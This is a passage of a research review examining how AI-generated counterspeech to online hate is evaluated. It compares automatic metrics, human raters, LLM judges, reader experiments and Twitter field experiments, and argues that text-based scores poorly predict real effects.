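A τ of −0.43 is therefore not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the agreement between the two groups of raters narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The τ of −0.71 meets it, but the researchers compared three versions of the automatic ranking with two groups of raters, and this is the most extreme of the six results. Multiplying its p-value by six, a crude but common correction, gives about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

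The seven set-ups are also less varied than they may appear. Three use the unmodified model and four use fine-tuned versions of it, so 12 of the 21 pairs compare a fine-tuned model with the unmodified one. If raters dislike the effects of fine-tuning on this model, most of those 12 pairs will favor the unmodified model, and the study will in effect have repeated one comparison many times.

The researchers selected the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked set-ups for rating. If the automatic scores measured anything that raters value, comparing these extremes should have made it easy to see. The lack of a positive correlation is therefore fairly strong evidence against the scores. But nobody rated the other 29 set-ups, so the negative correlation may not hold for them.

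These automatic scores do not seem to have been a useful guide to which set-up people would like. Seven set-ups are too few to support the stronger claim that high scores predict low ratings.

### Why the automatic ranking went wrong

Two of the set-ups had the same information in their prompts: the comment, the conversation and the author's past comments. One used the unmodified model and the other a model fine-tuned on Multi-Target CONAN and ordinary Reddit replies. The fine-tuned model came first in its group in the automatic ranking, and the unmodified model came last.

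| Automatic score | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Readability (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| "Adaptation" (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Relevance (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Similarity to author's vocabulary (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Similarity to author's style (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.52 |

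The fine-tuned model's largest advantages are in the top three rows. Its replies were short and simple, which raises readability. The unmodified model tended to repeat itself, and 90 per cent of replies from set-ups without fine-tuning contained at least one stock phrase of moderation, which lowers diversity. "Adaptation" measures how much a set-up's replies differ from the baseline's, so replies that sound like the baseline score lower. The raters liked how the baseline sounded, so part of their disagreement with the ranking came from how the ranking was calculated.

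The replies explain much of the raters' preference. One commenter complained that "red tide" was a foolish political slogan because a real red tide kills fish, and the fine-tuned model replied that it was more about the colour than anything else. This reply is relevant, polite and short, but it doesn't counter anything. Cima and colleagues built an automatic check for such replies, which labels a reply "unframed" if it has no instruction addressed to "you", no appeal to a norm such as respect, and no command at the start. The check labelled the fine-tuned model's replies unframed for 90.6 per cent of the comments, and none of the unmodified model's replies.

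The share of replies that failed as counterspeech was probably below 90.6 per cent, because the check detects a style of speaking. "Most people from X who come here work and pay taxes" contains no instruction, appeal to a norm or command, so the check would flag it, although charity staff would recognise it as counterspeech. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on Multi-Target CONAN alone, 82.8 per cent of its replies were unframed. They attribute this to the dataset, whose replies tend to rebut a claim without addressing its author. Many flagged replies were still useless, such as the red tide example, and raters gave flagged replies lower marks for adequacy.

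The raters' preference has a similar weakness. The instructions defined counterspeech in terms of respectful, constructive communication, which the unmodified model repeatedly called for in its replies. In one example, a commenter had apologised for forgetting about "that idiot". With the conversation in its prompt, the unmodified model asked the commenter not to use derogatory language about the residents of Saskatchewan and invited a productive and inclusive discussion. People may have rated such replies highly because they sounded like a moderator's. Across the seven set-ups, average adequacy correlated strongly with the use of commands (0.93), but within a set-up, no such stylistic feature predicted which replies people preferred.

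The raters also saw only the 20 most typical replies from each set-up. In choosing these, the researchers unintentionally removed every reply with a toxicity score above 0.5, which made up between 3 and 13 per cent of the fine-tuned models' replies. The raters would probably have marked the fine-tuned models even lower if they had seen the complete output.

### When raters disagree with one another

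Individual raters hardly agreed, so one person's rating of a reply was almost no help in predicting another's. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It averaged 0.004 over the seven questions (the raters who saw context answered an extra one, on how personalised the reply seemed).

The two groups could still produce similar rankings because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the noise. If single ratings typically vary by about one point, the average of 2,444 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.04 points. An average can therefore show a tiny difference between set-ups that no individual rater would reliably notice. With an alpha this low, the differences between replies must have been very small compared with the differences between people.

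Cima and colleagues suggest that people have different expectations of counterspeech, and see this as a reason to adapt replies to their audience. Older raters gave somewhat lower marks for persuasiveness, with correlations of about −0.2 between age and rating. But careless answers would also produce an alpha near zero. The researchers excluded people who answered too fast, failed control questions or gave the same answer throughout, which would catch only the most obvious cases. Asking the same people to rate the same replies again would help distinguish carelessness from real differences in taste, because people with real but unusual tastes should repeat their answers. In their 2026 study of classifiers, Zheng and colleagues had the two experts who labelled strategies repeat the task after eight weeks. The new labels closely matched the agreed ones, with a kappa of 0.8 or higher, though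 labelling a strategy is easier than predicting persuasion.

### What people prefer

Researchers can also show people several replies and ask which they like best, instead of asking for marks out of five. In *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023) used both methods. They made fake screenshots of 60 hateful tweets, each followed by a reply from one of three systems. GPT-2 and GPT-3 identified the tweet's target and implied claim, and a program inserted these into templates, such as a request not to make the claim. The May 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote replies without templates. All 29 participants judged all 60 tweets, giving 1,740 tweet-participant pairs.

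Participants answered four questions about each reply. For what the researchers called quality, they judged whether the reply showed a correct understanding of the author and whether it mentioned the right target. For perceived effectiveness, they judged whether it could make the targets feel better and whether it could help other users empathise with them. They then chose a favourite.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | GPT-2 |
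|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the author fully | 72.8% | 76.0% | 59.4% |
| Mentioned the right target | 62.8% | 90.7% | 84.1% |
| Could make targets feel better (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.40 | 3.15 |
| Could help others empathise (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.21 |
| Chosen as favourite | 40.9% | 35.1% | 16.8% |

In the remaining 7.3 per cent of cases, participants wanted none of the three. Some said the post was so hateful that every reply was too soft, or that the platform should simply ban the author.

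The researchers concluded that quality predicted people's preferences and perceived effectiveness did not. If so, a preference test doesn't measure which reply people think would work, let alone which one does. But the analysis supports this conclusion only weakly. The researchers used participants' answers about their favourite replies to predict which system had written each one. This shows how favourites from ChatGPT differed from favourites from GPT-2, but not how favourites differed from the replies that people rejected. For example, mentioning the right target lowered the predicted chance that ChatGPT had written the favourite (coefficient −1.645). ChatGPT mentioned the target less often because its prompt didn't ask it to, and people often chose its replies anyway, so the result surely doesn't mean that people prefer replies that get the target wrong. A better test would compare each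 favourite with the two replies that the same person rejected.

The conflict seems smaller in the table, where the three systems rank in the same order on both effectiveness questions as they do in preference. With only three systems, that could easily be a coincidence. "Quality" also covered only understanding and targeting, not style, accuracy or strength of argument.

One tweet complained that the English Defence League, a far-right group, had attacked Muslims but spared black people. GPT-3's reply restated the complaint accurately and then accused the tweet's author of hate speech against the League. ChatGPT replied with a general appeal for equality that would fit almost any hateful post. Thirteen of the 29 participants preferred GPT-2's blunter reply, which called the tweet racist and offensive to Muslims. GPT-3's reply nevertheless got the highest score of the three for understanding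 the author.

Preference tests are better suited to the narrower question of whether a particular change improves a reply. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, had a language model answer posts that combined hate with false claims. They gave the model guidelines and articles from fact-checkers, guidelines and reports from charities, or a mixture of the two. Then 23 experts from both fields revised the drafts. The model produced an adequate reply in only 40 per cent of cases.

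The experts' revisions were moderate, averaging fewer than four edits for every ten words. They made the text less repetitive and easier to read, and removed stereotyped expressions that the model often used. People who compared the two versions chose the edited one 68 per cent of the time for following the guidelines, 64 per cent for completeness and 63 per cent for naturalness. This is good evidence that experts still add something readers notice. However, people chose the unedited version about a third of the time, and none of the three questions concerned the text's effect on anyone.

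Naturalness is a doubtful goal. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) found that both people and algorithms could tell machine-written replies from human ones, and that the machine-written ones were more polite and less focused. Fine-tuning made them more human-like. It had the same effect in the study by Cima and colleagues, but the replies that sounded more human received lower ratings for adequacy and persuasiveness.

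### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that is given a hateful post, a reply, a criterion and a scale, and rates the reply with a number. It doesn't need a reference reply, so an unusual rebuttal can get a high mark. In an early example, *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* used models to score replies on five aspects taken from charities' guidelines, and reported strong agreement with human ratings, though on only 180 replies.

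In *CSEval*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test. For 2,223 hateful posts, they collected 7,926 replies from five systems, ranging from DialoGPT to GPT-4. Five experts, who had published papers or written theses on hate speech or counterspeech, rated the replies on four dimensions. The experts agreed with each other much more than the crowd workers had, with an alpha of 0.47 in the first round and 0.68 in the second.

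The researchers then used Spearman's ρ to measure how well automatic methods reproduced the experts' ratings. Spearman's ρ is a correlation between rankings, so it is 1 if the method and the experts put all the replies in the same order.

| Dimension | What the experts rated | ROUGE-L | Calibrated GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (1 to 5) | Does the reply address the post's central theme? | 0.20 | 0.69 |
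| Coherence (1 to 5) | Does it make specific, logical arguments? | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Aggressiveness (1 to 5, lower is better) | How confrontational or abusive is it? | −0.16 | 0.45 |
| Suitableness (1 to 3) | Could somebody post it without editing? | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Hengle and colleagues calibrated the judge by using expert ratings to improve its instructions. They showed the model some rated replies and asked it to write a list of steps for scoring new ones. They repeated this with different examples to get many candidate lists, tested each list on a set of 500 rated replies, and kept those whose scores correlated best with the experts'. They then showed the model the three replies on which its scores differed most from the experts' and asked it to revise the steps. They did not change the wording of the general task or the definition of the dimension.

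Averaged over the four dimensions, GPT-4 had a ρ of 0.43 with a simple prompt, 0.53 when it wrote its own steps without seeing ratings, and 0.58 after calibration. BERTScore, the best of the similarity measures, had 0.19. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older scores. A negative correlation with aggressiveness is a good sign in a measure of general quality, because replies with higher scores are less aggressive, but it lowers the average. Reversing the sign would raise BERTScore's average to about 0.22 and ROUGE-L's to 0.23, still far below GPT-4's.

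The cheaper open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, did much worse as judges, averaging 0.28 and 0.34 after calibration. Mistral had done slightly better with steps it wrote itself. A developer can't assume that another model will judge well just because GPT-4 did.

The figures for GPT-4 may also overstate how well it would choose between two good drafts. DialoGPT's replies and GPT-4's differ greatly in quality. A judge that simply rated every GPT-4 reply above every DialoGPT reply would still correlate with the experts, who presumably also favoured GPT-4's replies. Cima and colleagues found this pattern with commands, which predicted average adequacy across set-ups but did not help predict the rating of a particular reply. Calculating ρ separately for each system would show whether GPT-4's judgments have the same limitation.

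Hengle and colleagues also combined the four dimensions into one score and compared it with people's own rankings of replies. All the judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because poor rankings also score high on NDCG. If five replies are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a random order averages about 0.81, and the exact reverse of the right order gets 0.61.

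### Tournaments

A model judge can also compare two replies directly. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* used such comparisons to run tournaments between systems. For each hateful post, the model JudgeLM scores replies from two systems, then gives an explanation. The system with the higher score wins the match, and the results of many matches produce a ranking. Comparing every pair of six systems would take 15 matches per post.

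A judge comparing two replies to the same post only has to rank the better one higher, so its scores need not mean the same thing from one post to the next. But the order in which the replies appear can influence a judge, so the prompt told JudgeLM to ignore the order. Running every match twice, with the replies swapped the second time, is a more dependable precaution.

The prompt described JudgeLM's job as checking the quality of an answer and did not define a good counter-narrative. JudgeLM therefore applied a standard learned in training, presumably from the general question-answering it was trained to assess. In this respect a developer learns less from the tournament than from CSEval's four dimensions, because a winning system may be more relevant, better argued or simply more fluent.

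In a November 2026 study, Alali and colleagues tried both methods on CSEval's expert ratings. Turning separate marks into comparisons between pairs substantially improved agreement with the experts for some combinations of model and dimension. But the models agreed much more with one another than with people. On coherence, two open models, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, had a kappa of 0.76 with each other when comparing pairs, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts.

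Shared errors make a panel of several model judges less useful than it appears. A majority vote among five judges will remove many errors if the errors are independent. But judges that have learned similar tendencies from similar training data will make the same errors, and their agreement will look like confirmation even when they are wrong.

### Do judges favour machine-written text?

Model judges might all tend to favour text that language models write. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method* raised this concern about counterspeech specifically, but there is still little evidence for it. Hengle and colleagues list bias, leniency and sensitivity to prompt wording among the known problems of model judges, and say they did not analyse any of them. Their data could not easily reveal a preference for machine-written text, because machines wrote all 7,926 of the rated replies. GPT-4 also judged replies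 that it had written itself, so it may have scored them too highly.

A judge that gives machine-written replies higher marks isn't necessarily biased, since the replies might be better. To establish bias, a researcher would need to collect human ratings of both kinds of reply and show that the judge favors the machine's text more than people do. The edited and unedited replies from Martone and colleagues would suit this test well. People preferred the edited versions in roughly two thirds of comparisons, so a judge that chose them only half the time would be overvaluing the model's original wording.

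Human raters may have a similar weakness. In the Reddit study, raters gave the highest adequacy scores to the replies they thought were most likely written by an AI. A model judge could agree with them on those replies because both score a courteous moderator's tone highly, and that agreement would then count as evidence that the judge is reliable.

### From agreement to real effects

Suppose that a future judge reproduces expert ratings very closely. Whether it can predict the effects of replies still depends on how well the experts can. In statistical terms, let *a* be the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters', and *b* the correlation between the raters' scores and the replies' real effects. The correlation between the judge's scores and the effects must then lie between these limits:

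ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, the limits are −0.15 and 0.69. A judge that agrees closely with raters could therefore be useless at predicting effects, or even slightly misleading. It could also predict them better than the raters do, if it avoids the rater errors that matter, and we can't tell which is true from its agreement with raters alone.

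The limits are much wider for existing judges. If we treat calibrated GPT-4's average of 0.58 as an ordinary correlation, *b* would have to be above about 0.8 to guarantee a positive correlation between the judge's scores and real effects. It would be surprising if anyone could predict strangers' online behaviour that well from one reply. None of the studies of raters or judges described here measured *b*, because none observed an author, a bystander or a target after a reply.

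Some of the rating scales build in assumptions about which replies work. Hengle and colleagues define a less aggressive reply as a more effective one, and their definition of suitableness includes a reply's potential impact on the listener. A judge that learns these scales well will rate gentle replies highly. If a sharp rebuke would do more to stop a particular author, both the experts' ratings and the judge's would favor the wrong reply, and the correlation between them would be just as high.

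Raters in the study by Cima and colleagues gave some contextualised replies the highest marks for persuading their recipients. But the researchers also cite a field experiment in which contextualised replies made recipients more toxic, which gives them a specific reason to worry that ratings may not reflect real-world effects.

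## Controlled experiments on readers

In a controlled experiment, researchers measure how a reply affects the participants themselves, instead of asking them to guess how it would affect someone else. They show a randomly chosen group an exchange that includes counterspeech, and show everyone else the exchange without it. They then record each person's attitudes, sense of what other users approve of, and willingness to step in. Because the groups are assigned at random, a clear difference between large groups is probably an effect of the reply.

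The meaning of the result depends on what the comparison group sees. If they see the hateful post with no reply, the experiment tests whether replying is better than silence. If they see the post with a neutral reply, it tests whether opposing the hate does more than replying neutrally.

### Two weeks in a mock forum

For a doctoral dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, Cypris (2024) built an imitation forum and had 856 German adults visit it up to five times over two weeks. On each visit they saw 16 news headlines with comments supposedly from other users, at least four of them hateful. For the first three visits, one group saw replies opposing three of the four hateful comments, while the other saw only neutral replies or none. Cypris wanted to know whether participants would reply to the fourth hateful comment, which had no replies. On the last two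 visits, neither group saw any counterspeech, and Cypris looked at responses to the first hateful comment.

Participants also said how likely they would be to criticise a hateful comment, or react in other ways, if they saw one in a hypothetical forum outside the study.

| Visit | Wrote counterspeech: neutral group | Wrote counterspeech: counterspeech group | Stated likelihood elsewhere, 1 to 7: neutral group | Stated likelihood elsewhere, 1 to 7: counterspeech group |
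|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 17.1% | 3.53 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.6% | not asked | not asked |
| 3 | 16.3% | 18.1% | not asked | not asked |
| 4 | 20.6% | 26.5% | 3.49 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 17.5% | 25.3% | 3.53 | 3.52 |

Over all five visits, people in the counterspeech group wrote counterspeech 20.2 per cent of the time, against 15.5 per cent in the neutral group. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap could be from about one to nine percentage points. The observed gap was very small on the second and third visits, which may be chance, since Cypris found no reliable change in the effect over time. On the fifth visit, six days after anyone had last seen counterspeech, the gap was as large as on the first.

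The replies also changed what people thought was normal in the forum. On a scale from 1 to 7, the counterspeech group agreed more strongly that users there speak out against hate speech (4.37 vs 3.09 on the first visit, 4.80 vs 2.95 on the third). Cypris estimates that this belief accounts for about half of the effect on commenting. That estimate is less secure than the main result, because Cypris randomised the counterspeech and not the belief. In the neutral group, people who thought the forum opposed hate speech were less likely to comment. Cypris suggests that right-leaning participants may account for this, if they did not regard the attacks as hate speech.

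The main effect of the replies was to change how people responded to other hateful comments, including some they read days later, and a text score could not have detected this.

### Intentions and behaviour

The two groups gave almost the same answers about what they would do elsewhere, and there were enough participants to rule out a difference of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. Cypris found the same pattern in an experiment with 866 students and retirees, who saw hateful comments about Czechs and Faroe Islanders. Counterspeech from another user led more of them to write their own but did not raise their stated likelihood of speaking up in daily life.

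Cypris concludes that counterspeech may affect intentions and behaviour differently. Earlier research supports the general point, since it found that people say they would confront prejudice more often than they do. But participants in these experiments commented in a forum where they had just seen people speak out, whereas they stated their intentions about responding to hate speech elsewhere. They may have learned a norm that they thought applied only to that forum. Asking how they would respond to the next hateful comment in the same forum would help separate the two explanations.

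Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, measured only what readers intended to do. They showed 246 adults in Britain a short Twitter thread with an anti-Chinese reply. Four groups also each saw a different type of response, which educated the reply's writer, called on others to intervene, changed the subject or abused the writer. A fifth group saw no response. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to do eight things, including reporting the anti-Chinese tweet, comforting the person it attacked and sharing it.

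Jia and Schumann found one of the nine effects they predicted. Changing the subject made people more inclined to ignore the hateful tweet (an average of 4.16, against 3.62 with no response). But the average after the educational response was almost as high, at 4.10. They had not planned to test that difference, so it is only weak evidence that changing the subject is less distinctive than it looks. Perhaps some readers feel they can ignore a hateful tweet once anybody has answered it.

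The other null results are compatible with a modest benefit from some of the responses, or a modest harm. Each group had about 50 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The effect on commenting in the mock forum is equivalent to about 0.18 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of two groups would need about 480 people in each to detect it. Jia and Schumann acknowledge that they could detect only medium to large effects.

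Even an anonymous questionnaire may not reveal what people would do. Jia and Schumann asked about intentions twice, the second time after reminding participants that their answers were confidential. They expected the reminder to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. Two answers changed significantly, as participants became more willing to educate the author and less willing to side with them. Both changes made the answers more respectable, yet Jia and Schumann take them as a sign that the reminder worked.

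### Better ratings without more willingness

*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked the same people to rate replies and to report their willingness to act, so it can test whether the two are correlated. The replies came from a chatbot called Civilbot, which the researchers created, and GPT-5 had written them in advance. Each reply either was or wasn't a question, had a friendly or a sharp tone, and appealed to reason or to emotion, which gives eight possible strategies.

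The 52 participants were aged 18 to 27, and nearly all were university students. The researchers selected people who were interested in sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. Each participant chose eight discussions on an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and saw each strategy once, in random order. They answered questions after reading the hateful post and again after reading Civilbot's reply.

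On average, readers rated the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of the replies' reasons. The next table shows how much each choice affected the answers. It uses Cohen's f, for which 0.10 is conventionally a small effect and 0.25 a medium one. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Choice | Perceived quality | Acceptance | Change in confidence and willingness to act |
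|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or emotion | 0.21* | 0.24* | 0.04 |
| Question or not | 0.15* | 0.11* | 0.01 |
| Friendly or sharp tone | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Compared with emotional replies, replies that appealed to reason got better quality ratings but did not make participants measurably more willing to act. The difference in ratings was clear when the tone was friendly (0.34) but small and not significant when it was sharp (0.10). One of the worst-rated strategies, a sharp emotional statement, was followed by relatively high willingness to participate. This finding is exploratory, and Wang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

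Interviews suggested why highly rated replies might not lead people to act. Some participants felt encouraged by a good reply, while others thought it had already said what they would have said. A poor reply discouraged one person, who reasoned that the AI knew more about the topic and had still done badly. Another could not resist correcting a reply that missed the point. If a better reply prompts some bystanders to act and makes others feel they don't need to, the average may hardly change even though the reply influenced many people.

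The design is better for comparing strategies than for showing that Civilbot had any effect, because every group that read the hateful posts also saw a reply from Civilbot. Confidence and willingness rose slightly after the replies, but this might have happened anyway when people answered the same questions a second time.

Cosola and colleagues describe three studies by Wu and colleagues (2025), with 809 participants in total, that appear to favour the opposite strategy. People were more willing to engage when counterspeech was present, and empathetic replies increased their willingness more than factual ones. This is compatible with the advantage Wang and colleagues found for reason, because they measured ratings rather than intentions. But a developer who chose replies by their ratings could end up with a different strategy from one who chose them by readers' willingness to engage.

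The replies were also produced differently. In the work by Wu and colleagues, people checked the model's understanding of the hateful post and revised its replies by hand. Civilbot's replies came from a declared bot, which may have weakened emotional appeals in particular.

### Who readers think is speaking

Several Civilbot participants thought that "I stand with" a group meant nothing when a machine wrote it. One said they would believe the same statement from a real person. Others disliked the idea of a machine attacking a human, although the participants' own replies to the hateful posts tended to be sharp. These interview remarks suggest that tone and authorship interact, but Wang and colleagues could not test this by comparing reactions to the same reply with and without a bot label, because they labelled every reply as the platform's bot.

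Wu and colleagues studied the disclosure of AI authorship. According to Cosola and colleagues, participants were more willing to engage with AI-generated counterspeech when they did not know that an AI had written it. When AI authorship was disclosed, they trusted both human and AI counterspeakers less. If that also happens on real platforms, openly using bots could make readers trust human volunteers in the same thread less.

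*Testing the Effectiveness of Counterspeech to Mis- and Disinformation* (Bruns, 2025) reports on a workshop talk by Holger Heppner, who asked participants to rate the harm of toxic comments. Replies that called the comment inappropriate, evoked compassion for its targets or added facts each reduced the rated harm slightly, though the effect varied with the original comment. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' experiment, it did not seem to matter whether participants thought a computer had generated the reply. Heppner measured how harmful a comment seemed, while Wu and colleagues measured trust and willingness to engage, and a reader could accept a bot's point about a comment without wanting to join the bot in a discussion.

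Suspicion about authorship is also one proposed explanation for the harmful effects that Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) found on X in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*.

The speaker's social group may matter too. In the experiment with students and retirees, Cypris had either a student or a retiree answer the first hateful comment, then showed participants a second one that nobody had answered. The statistical model implies these rates of counterspeech against the second comment:

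| Who answered the first hateful comment | After counterspeech | After a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody from the participant's own group | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| Somebody from the other group | 15.9% | 14.2% |

Counterspeech seems to have had more effect when it came from the participant's own group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two earlier experiments could not test this idea properly. In one, Cypris attributed a reply to a student from either the participant's university or its rival, but participants felt equally close to both. Cypris also presented the replier as either a student or a chatbot. This could have shown how the effect of the same words depends on whether they come from a person or a machine, but Cypris did not pursue that comparison in the dissertation.

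Evidence is mixed on whether labeling a reply as machine-written weakens it, and the effect probably depends on the kind of reply and the outcome measured. A text quality score would be the same with or without the label.

### Conversations with people who hold the belief

Most of these experiments recruited people who were unlikely to agree with the hateful post. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported a trial with a very different group. For ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave the evidence they found convincing and rated their confidence in it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

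- a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk the belief;
- a conversation with the same model about working from home;
- a short statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counter-arguments.

The second condition shows whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change people's answers. The third resembles a bare denunciation. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief compared with these controls, and ADL describes the reduction as durable. It also made people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable towards them. This last result is especially relevant to counterspeech because someone could give up a false claim about a group and still dislike its members.

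The result also qualifies the advice from Benesch and her collaborators that facts rarely persuade people committed to a view. Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work on other conspiracy theories in which the model's answers worked mainly because of their factual content. The effect persisted when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, so an AI label may matter less in this kind of conversation than on a reply to a hateful post.

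But a developer can't assume that one public reply would do the same. The participants had agreed to a conversation and explained their reasons beforehand, so the model could address the evidence that each of them found convincing. They could object and get an answer. Nobody else was watching, so they could change their minds without losing standing with friends or followers. The author of a hateful post usually hasn't asked for a conversation, and whoever replies has to guess at the author's reasons. The reply is public and may be the only one the author reads. It also has to work for bystanders, who may prefer a plain rejection to a patient answer to an antisemite's arguments.

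Rabb and colleagues measured belief and favourability rather than posting, and a person can believe a conspiracy theory without posting about it. The trial is good evidence that facts can change the minds of some people with hostile beliefs when they are willing to discuss those beliefs. It does not show how many people who write hateful posts would accept such a conversation.

### Readers who have to read

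Experiments also guarantee a level of attention that a platform can't. Wang and colleagues showed Civilbot's reply only after participants had finished the first set of questions, so that nobody would overlook it. In the experiment with students and retirees, almost a quarter of the paid participants who saw the material still answered comprehension questions wrongly, and Cypris excluded them (269 of 1,135).

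This makes the effect of reading a reply easier to detect, but it overstates the effect of posting one. Suppose reading counterspeech raises the share of people who speak up by 4.7 percentage points, as in the mock forum, but only one in ten users who pass the thread reads the counterspeech. If the other nine are unaffected, the average increase across all users is less than half a point. That might still be worthwhile in a thread with thousands of visitors, but a field experiment would need a very large sample to detect it.

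Speaking up was also unusually safe in the mock forum, because nobody replied to the comments people posted. Cypris notes that this may explain why participants reported little fear, and that fear of retaliation could stop some people from commenting on a real platform. A study's design can also suppress behaviour. A researcher was present during the Civilbot sessions, and one participant said the lack of privacy had kept them silent.

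The largest gap in these experiments is that they include few people who post or endorse hate speech. Only eight of the 246 people in the study by Jia and Schumann admitted that they had ever posted it, and Wang and colleagues excluded people who endorsed it. Nearly half of Jia and Schumann's participants were Chinese, and so belonged to the group that the tweet attacked. Their average answers therefore combine the reactions of targets and other bystanders, but provide almost no evidence about how people who post hate speech react. To study those people, Cypris had to use X instead of a mock forum, replying to users who had posted a racial slur.

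## Field experiments with prewritten messages

People who post hate speech seldom volunteer for experiments about it, so researchers study them on the platforms where they post. In a field experiment on counterspeech, researchers find users who have posted something hateful, send a message to a randomly chosen group of them, and observe what all of them do afterwards. In the experiments described here, people wrote the messages in advance, so every user in a group received the same wording or one of a few variants.

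### How such an experiment runs

*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairly typical experiment, run on Twitter between November 2021 and January 2022. The researchers collected English tweets that contained slurs or the names of commonly attacked groups, and used a classifier to rank them by how likely they were to be xenophobic. They then read the tweets themselves, because a word list matches news stories about migrants as well as attacks on them. They left out verified accounts, accounts with fewer than five followers, jokes, and users who seemed to be bots or children. This left 2,441 users, most of them probably in the United States.

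Each user had a 30 per cent chance of receiving no reply and a 17.5 per cent chance of receiving each of four kinds of reply. The replies came from six accounts the team had opened at least four weeks earlier. The profile pictures showed distant figures from behind, so they did not reveal race or gender. To make each account look like an ordinary user's, the team bought it about 900 followers and posted neutral messages between the replies. The team replied publicly within 24 hours of the hateful tweet. Four weeks later, they checked whether the tweet was still there and counted the xenophobic tweets the user had sent since.

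In the group that received no reply, 5.1 per cent of users deleted their tweet. Gennaro and colleagues considered sending neutral replies to a comparison group but decided against it, since any engagement might have given the hateful tweet more attention. Experiments of this kind involve deception, because users don't know they are in a study. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Munger did not tell users afterwards either, partly because doing so would have revealed his identity to people with a record of harassment.

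### Assigned a message, or reached by it

Researchers decide who is assigned a message, but they can't make anyone read it. They can therefore measure the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to receive the message and everyone assigned not to, whether or not the message reached them. This avoids the bias that would come from comparing people who read the message with people who didn't. People who log in often are more likely to see a message, and they also post more of everything, including hate.

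In an invented example, 1,000 users assigned to receive a message send 950 hateful posts, and 1,000 users assigned to receive nothing send 1,000. The intention-to-treat effect is −0.05 posts per user. If the message reached only 400 of the first group, and had no effect on the other 600, those 400 people must account for the whole reduction:

effect on people reached = intention-to-treat effect / share reached = −0.05 / 0.4 = −0.125 posts per user

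The first figure is more useful to a charity deciding whether to run a campaign, because it includes everyone who scrolls past. The second is closer to what a controlled experiment on attentive readers measures.

Some accounts also disappear before researchers can measure the outcome. Gennaro and colleagues lost 339 of their 2,441 users, 253 of them because Twitter suspended the account, and analysed the remaining 2,102. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would include everyone. They also repeated the analysis with the missing users included, assuming the same outcome for all of them, and got similar results.

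### The same words from different senders

Munger studied white men on Twitter who had directed an anti-black slur at another user in August or September 2015. He chose men who had used offensive terms in at least 3 per cent of their recent tweets, and excluded exchanges that looked like banter between friends. This left 242 men. The control group received no message, and each of the other men received a reply reminding him that his language hurt real people.

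Munger used the same wording every time but varied the apparent sender. He gave the accounts cartoon profile pictures with identical features and clothes, and changed only the skin colour and the name, so that the sender appeared to be a white man or a black man. He bought followers for some accounts, giving them between 500 and 550, and left the rest with ten or fewer. He assigned between 44 and 50 men to each of the four resulting kinds of sender.

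Only replies from white men with many followers significantly reduced the use of the slur. In the first week, the men who received them used it 0.26 fewer times per day than the control group, after allowing for earlier behaviour. The reduction averaged 0.11 per day over the first month and was no longer distinguishable from zero after two months. Munger estimates that a one-sentence reply from a stranger led the 50 men in this group to tweet the slur 186 fewer times in the month, a modest reduction of about four tweets each.

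A researcher could not have told from the men's answers to the reply which kind of sender would work. About 30 per cent of the men answered, at much the same rate for all four kinds of sender. The answers were also about equally vitriolic, and the number of men who called the sender the slur did not differ significantly between the white and black accounts.

### What follows from identical text

A score computed from the text alone gives identical messages the same value, so it cannot predict any difference in their effects. This applies to ROUGE, toxicity classifiers, and human raters or model judges given only the text.

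The same point can be put in terms of variance, which measures how widely the effects of replies differ:

total variance in effects = variance between the average effects of different texts + average variance among uses of the same text

A text score can explain at most the first part on the right. Munger's experiment used only one text, so that part was zero, and even a perfect score would have explained none of the variation between senders.

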